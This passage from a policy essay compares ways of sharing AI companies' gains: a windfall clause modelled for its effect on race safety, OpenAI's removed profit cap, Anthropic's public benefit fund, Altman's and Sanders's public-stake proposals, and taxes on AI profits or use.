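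The clause reduces the pressure to race because the donated part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins, so the companies compete only for the rest. In the model, they behave as if their enmity had fallen from *e* to *e*(1 − *w*)/(1 − *wd*).

Suppose two companies can see each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. In this version of the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and no clause, its safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The table shows what happens if *d* is 0.3. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

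| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity the companies act on | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 57% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 32% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both companies gain from a strong clause, because giving away most of a safe prize is better than keeping all of one that will probably be destroyed. The leader does best with a pledge of 68%, the smallest that removes the danger completely. A 10% pledge, which is about what the 2020 proposal would collect in the 2060 example, barely changes the risk. A clause designed to share wealth without overburdening companies may therefore do little for safety.

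Companies that sign before anyone knows who is ahead need to pledge more, because the race might turn out to be almost tied, and only a promise to give away the entire prize guarantees safety in every case. In the main example, with two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and skill levels from 0 to 2, the average chance of disaster without a clause is about 23%. Both companies would rather pledge everything than have no clause if *d* is at most about 0.42. With five companies, the chance of disaster rises to about 45%, and they would sign with *d* as high as 0.67. At that level, each company would rather a rival kept the prize than see it donated, but it dislikes the danger even more.

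So companies in the model are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to get signatures.

They also conclude that companies would have no reason to abandon an early clause after learning who was ahead, which seems too optimistic. With *d* at 0.3, a leader that has pledged everything gets 0.7. A leader that would have been more than 70% safe anyway would do better without the clause, and in the main example this happens in about two-thirds of races. In more than half of them, the leader is so far ahead that it would be perfectly safe without a clause. The leader might accept a weaker clause in some of the other races, but it would still be abandoning the one it signed. The model therefore strengthens the case for legal enforcement.

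The requirement that everyone sign protects signatories from rivals that refuse, but it also lets one refusal cancel the clause. The holdout might be a company that expects to win easily, or a government with its own AI project. Bova and colleagues say future work should consider races with several winners and competitors other than firms. Their model assumes that only one company wins, that a disaster hurts every company equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. If several companies can prosper together, or if most of the harm from an accident falls on the public, a clause could do much less to make companies careful.

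### What became of OpenAI's profit cap?

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the cap, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. (The 2020 windfall clause report discloses that OpenAI helped fund it and employed its lead author.)

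The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares instead. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued them at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* and said that the foundation still controlled the company. The foundation will get more shares if the company's value reaches a certain milestone. Since the company was worth $500 billion at the time, the foundation held about 26%. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft held 27%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now benefit in proportion from any rise in the company's value, so there is no longer a point beyond which the gains go to charity.

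The new arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI does fairly well and worse if it earns a windfall, which is the case a windfall clause is meant to cover. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors had put in $10 billion, all of it subject to the 100-times cap, and that nobody else had a claim. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the cap but would get $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4 trillion under the cap but would get only $1.3 trillion from the stake.

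Investors had a lot to do with OpenAI's decision to lift the cap. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on the restructuring and on lifting the cap. According to eWeek, SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion. At least $10 billion was at stake on either account, so the fear of losing investors to companies that have made no such promise is realistic.

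A windfall clause might frighten investors less than the cap did. An investor who had reached the cap could receive nothing more, while the 2020 proposal would leave shareholders at least half of every additional dollar before tax. If all the leading developers signed together, investors would have fewer other places to put their money.

The cap was also easier to remove than a well-drafted clause would be. OpenAI needed approval from Microsoft and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?*. The attorneys general had resisted a 2024 plan to eliminate the non-profit, which stayed in charge under the compromise, but they accepted the end of the cap. The people around the world whom the non-profit is supposed to benefit had no vote.

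The non-profit also had conflicting interests, because it was entitled to the profits above the cap but controlled the company that wanted SoftBank's money. A charity with no role in running OpenAI would have had less reason to give up its claim. A future clause would be harder to undo if the company owed the money to several independent charities in different countries, each able to refuse a change and sue for payment.

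## How do current plans to share AI's gains compare with a windfall clause?

A windfall clause would collect nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI today, because payments start at about $125 billion in annual profit. The main plans of 2026 would move money or shares much sooner. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a fund. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that every large American developer give the government 5%, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take 50%. The investment firm Bridgewater proposed a tax on AI use.

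Apart from the tax, these plans involve shares. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so it can be worth a lot before the company has earned much. It can also lose most of its value even if the company does nothing wrong.

### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, about a month before it first sold shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic would own outright. The fund could give to charities, pay particular groups of people directly or address AI's effects on jobs, but it could not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. It received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

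Anthropic confirms in its summary of the announcement that the stake is meant to grow with the company. According to both news reports, the stake would grow by another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50%. UA.News reports that this rise is measured from $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares in November, so the first increase would come at about $124.50. The board can decide not to add the shares.

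The wording in The Straits Times fits two ways of counting the steps, and which one the board uses could matter more than the 2%. Suppose the price rises tenfold, to $830. If every $41.50 (half the starting price) counts as a step, there are 18 steps and the fund's stake reaches 41%. If each step must be 50% above the previous one, there are only five, and the stake reaches 15%. Anthropic would be worth about $14 trillion by then, so the difference between the two stakes would be more than $3.5 trillion.

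O'Keefe and colleagues saw promise in a windfall clause based on market value, and Anthropic's rule resembles one. But a signatory to a windfall clause would owe the money to someone else, who could sue for it.

Separately, Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and the company adds up to three shares for each one that an employee pledges to charity. Together with the fund, these pledges cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. The news site TechCrunch estimates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares could be worth about $156 billion, according to UA.News. Employees choose their own charities, and TechCrunch expects much of the money to go to AI safety research and to groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

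### Altman's 5% and Sanders's 50%

In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which holds shares or other assets for the benefit of a population. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had also been privately pitching a government stake to officials. By early July, the idea was for each of the major American developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, to put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which uses oil revenue to make yearly payments to residents, according to Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times.

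Tom's Hardware noted at the time that none of the other three companies had said it would take part, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* called the plan an early concept. Reports also differed on whether companies would have to contribute. Quartz wrote that the plan would "require" contributions and might need an act of Congress, while The Next Web called it voluntary. If it were voluntary, the fund's size would depend on how much companies chose to contribute.

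President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes, but his officials have different uses in mind. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the shares to finance Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June, without a cosponsor. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company like Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses, so that the public received shares only in the AI business. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the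 fund and vote its shares. Each year, 5% of the fund's value would go to direct payments and other measures to raise living standards.

The $200 million threshold creates a sudden jump in what a company owes, which O'Keefe and colleagues designed their brackets to avoid. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but with $1 million more, its owners would lose half the company. Many start-ups would keep their sales just below the threshold, or sell to a larger firm that had already paid the tax.

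A 50% stake might not give the commission voting control. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. If the tax did not cover that share, half of the ordinary voting shares would give the commission only about 25% of the vote.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | What triggers payment | Does it bind? | Who controls the money | Who benefits | People outside the US |
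|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Profits above a set share of gross world product | Yes, by contract, once a company signs | An independent fund or trust | Everyone, in the original proposal | Included |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% at the start, more if the share price rises | The board decides on any increase | A company that Anthropic owns | Whomever the fund chooses | Possible, but no guarantee |
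| Altman's plan | A company's contribution of 5% | Undecided | A government fund | The government and the American public | Nothing planned |
| Sanders's bill | $200 million in yearly AI sales | Yes, if it becomes law | A federal commission | The American public | Nothing planned |
| Tax on AI use | Use of AI | Yes, if it becomes law | The government that collects it | Whomever the legislature chooses | Only what their own governments collect |

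A 5% stake in a company would entitle its holder to more than the windfall clause would collect until the company's profits reached roughly $1.5 trillion a year before tax, given today's world economy. At $1 trillion, the clause's 2020 formula would collect about $9 billion, while the stakeholder would be entitled to about $40 billion of the profit left after federal tax, either in dividends or as growth in the value of the shares. At $5 trillion, the clause would collect about $760 billion, compared with about $200 billion for the stake.

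The clause and the stake could therefore complement each other. If AI made several companies fairly rich, the clause would collect little, but a fund that held 5% of each developer would still receive something. The clause would collect far more if one of those companies came to dominate the world economy.

### What would each person get?

Nobody has published a value for Altman's fund. Sanders's office valued its proposed 50% stake at $7 trillion, which implies that the companies were worth $14 trillion in June. A reasonable round figure for Altman's fund is $800 billion, or 5% of companies worth $16 trillion. The table is based on assumed populations of 345 million for the United States and 8.3 billion for the world.

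| Fund | Each US resident, once | Each US resident, yearly at 4% | Each person in the world, once | Each person in the world, yearly at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, $80 billion | $232 | $9 | $10 | $0.39 |
| 5% stakes, $800 billion | $2,300 | $93 | $96 | $4 |
| Sanders's, $7 trillion | $20,300 | $812 | $843 | $34 |

The one-time sums only illustrate the size of each fund, since selling $7 trillion of shares at once would drive down their price. At the 5% payout in the bill, each American would get $1,014 a year, which matches the "more than $1,000" promised in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But the bill lets Congress spend some of the payout on things like health care and housing, which would reduce the cheques.

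Alaska's fund is a misleading model for a 5% stake because so few people share it. It held more than $89 billion in 2026, or around $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. An $800 billion national fund would hold around $2,300 per person.

A 5% payout also uses up the fund's shares unless the companies pay dividends, which young technology companies rarely do. Without dividends, the commission would have to sell one share in 20 every year, whatever the price. After ten years it would have 60% of its original shares, and its stake in each company would have fallen from 50% to 30%. The cheques could still grow if share prices rose fast enough, but the commission would lose voting power every year.

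Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, its wealth must benefit humanity. But his bill would pay only Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. He could reply that Congress answers to American voters and that other countries can tax AI themselves, though a country with no large AI company has no shares to take. Of the plans that rely on shares, only Anthropic's would let money go abroad, and Anthropic would decide how much.

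### What if the shares collapse?

At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. The valuation was therefore about 22 times annualized revenue, which makes sense only if Anthropic keeps growing quickly.

Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September. Some of its investors are also its suppliers. Zinner reports that Broadcom provides computing equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it and bought about $1 billion of stock in November. If customers bought less AI than Anthropic expects, its share price would fall, but it would still owe most of the money it has promised to spend.

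A 70% fall in share prices would cut Anthropic's fund from $80 billion to $24 billion and the yearly payment under Sanders's bill from $1,014 to about $304. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the bill's fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on the cheques would receive smaller ones.

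The best answer to this objection is that the public would still have more than it started with. Shares also pay most if AI succeeds and its owners replace a great many workers, which is the outcome that worries people most. A worker who lost a job to AI would at least own part of what replaced it. A fund could also sell some of its AI shares each year and buy a broad mix of investments, giving up part of a possible windfall in exchange for steadier payments.

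The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a 5% fund either rests on hype or falls far short of covering the damage AI would do. The second claim is hard to dispute, since $93 a year wouldn't replace anyone's wages. That is a good reason to treat a 5% stake as a small benefit rather than a substitute for unemployment insurance.

### Would an ordinary tax do better?

The US government already takes 21% of companies' profits in federal tax, which is a little like owning a fifth of every company without a vote. After this tax, a company keeps $79 of each $100 of profit, and the owner of a 5% stake has a claim to $3.95 of that. Raising the tax rate on these companies from 21% to about 25% would bring in nearly as much over time as Altman's plan, without the government owning any shares.

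A tax also avoids some legal trouble. The Next Web points out that taking half of a company's stock raises constitutional questions, and any owner who lost half a company would surely go to court. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect Sanders's bill to weaken American AI companies and drive them abroad. To discourage moves, the bill would tax a company that leaves if its managers stay in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same. But it couldn't stop someone from founding the next company in another country, and they would have much less reason to do that if they only faced a tax four percentage points higher.

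Taxes on profit and the windfall clause could both collect little for years, because heavy investment can keep a company's reported profit low. A public stake in the company would still capture any rise in its share price. Companies can shift profits to countries with lower taxes, and the next Congress can cut the tax rate. Congress could also sell the shares in a public fund, but voters who receive a yearly cheque from the fund would probably object more than they would to a corporate tax cut.

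The tax on AI use that Bridgewater proposed doesn't depend on profit. If customers around the world spent $400 billion a year on AI and every country taxed that spending at 5%, the tax would raise $20 billion. If half of that spending came from outside the United States, foreign governments would collect $10 billion without needing permission from Washington or any AI company. No other plan from 2026 would give foreign governments money they could count on.

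The drawback is that the tax falls on useful work as well as on gains. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay the same rate as an employer that uses it to cut staff, and both might use less AI. Countries with few AI customers would collect little, even if AI had eliminated their export jobs. A windfall clause could send money to those countries, and it wouldn't make AI more expensive for anyone.

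California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is considering a state fund paid for by taxes on AI productivity gains, according to The Next Web. Such a tax would come closer to capturing what people gain from AI, but would be much harder to collect, because a company's accounts don't show how much of its growth came from AI and how much from better managers or a good year.

A modest tax on profits looks better than a public stake for raising money from companies that are already profitable. It is simpler, and governments have a century of practice at it. A public stake is better if most of the wealth appears as rising share prices long before it appears as profit, as it has at Anthropic so far.

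### Who controls a company's own fund?

Anthropic's fund will hold non-voting shares, so the founders can't use them to increase their control over the company, as thezvi explains. But Anthropic owns the fund and its board decides whether the fund grows, so the board's election matters to anyone who hopes for money from it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its existing trustees choose new trustees. The founders effectively choose the other three directors. All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might join forces to do this if the trust resisted them over a safety decision. They could do the same in a dispute about the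 fund, and none of the people involved is accountable to the public.

Company control also affects what the fund is likely to pay for. The fund could give money to workers who lost their jobs to Anthropic's models, and Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "bolder approaches may be needed" on jobs. The fund seems less likely to pay for a lawsuit against Anthropic, or for a study showing that its models should come off the market. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on workers, which is equal to about 0.25% of the fund's value.

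In the fund's defence, it already exists, while Altman's plan and Sanders's bill had paid nobody by the end of the summer and no developer has signed a windfall clause. A fund controlled by one company can also act quickly and help people in countries that the US government would never put first. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how the fund will work and a report on its public benefit. The company could answer most of the objection by giving the shares to an independent charity with the right to sue for the promised increases.

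Elon Musk suggested that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, criticizes the government plans on similar grounds, since all of them would leave the shares with the government. Under direct ownership, no board or commission would control the money. But 850 million shares would give each American only about two and a half, worth around $220 in November, or provide one share for every ten people in the world. Many people would sell immediately, and reaching everyone in the world would be as hard as it would be for the Windfall Trust.

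### Can a government police a company it partly owns?

In June the Commerce Department's restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic at November's price, its stake would have been worth about $75 billion, and a 10% fall in the shares would have cost it $7.5 billion. With a 50% stake, the same fall would have cost $75 billion. Losses like these would give officials a reason to hope that a model's tests come out well, though they wouldn't justify leaving a dangerous model on sale.

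The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* argues that calling the payments a public dividend doesn't remove this conflict. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to public stakes and warns that they could lead to nationalization. Sacks worries that the government would interfere too much, while the critics worry that it would interfere too little, but both could be right about different decisions. For example, a government might meddle in where a company builds its data centres and still go easy on its safety tests.

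In a recent example, Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, until the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake in their businesses* recounts that he later boasted the stake had grown from $8.9 billion to more than $60 billion. He was treating the company's share price as his own success. We can't tell from one case whether ownership changed his mind, and Intel's chips don't pose the dangers that regulators look for in frontier models.

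The usual remedy is to keep the owner and the regulator apart. Independent managers could run the fund, hold only non-voting shares and have no contact with the officials who test models. This would help with everyday decisions, but less so shortly before an election, when a president could benefit from both higher cheques and a lenient regulator. Sanders's bill requires commissioners to promote public safety as well as the fund's finances, and reserves one seat for an expert in AI safety, but it gives them no rule for when the two goals conflict.

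A better reply, at least for large stakes with votes, is that an owner of half of both companies in the care-or-haste game gains nothing when one beats the other. The owner's return depends on their combined result, which is 6 if both are careful, 5 if only one is and 4 if neither is. It would therefore vote for care at both companies, so a fund like the one Sanders proposes could in principle reduce the pressure to race more directly than a windfall clause would.

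A 5% stake without votes would have no such effect. Even with a 50% stake, the fund would own nothing in Chinese companies, and it might vote for faster development to stay ahead of them. It could also profit if the American companies agreed to raise their prices, which is why competition authorities distrust investors who own large parts of several rivals. And if an accident would kill thousands of people abroad but barely move the share price, protecting the fund's value would give the commissioners little reason to prevent it.
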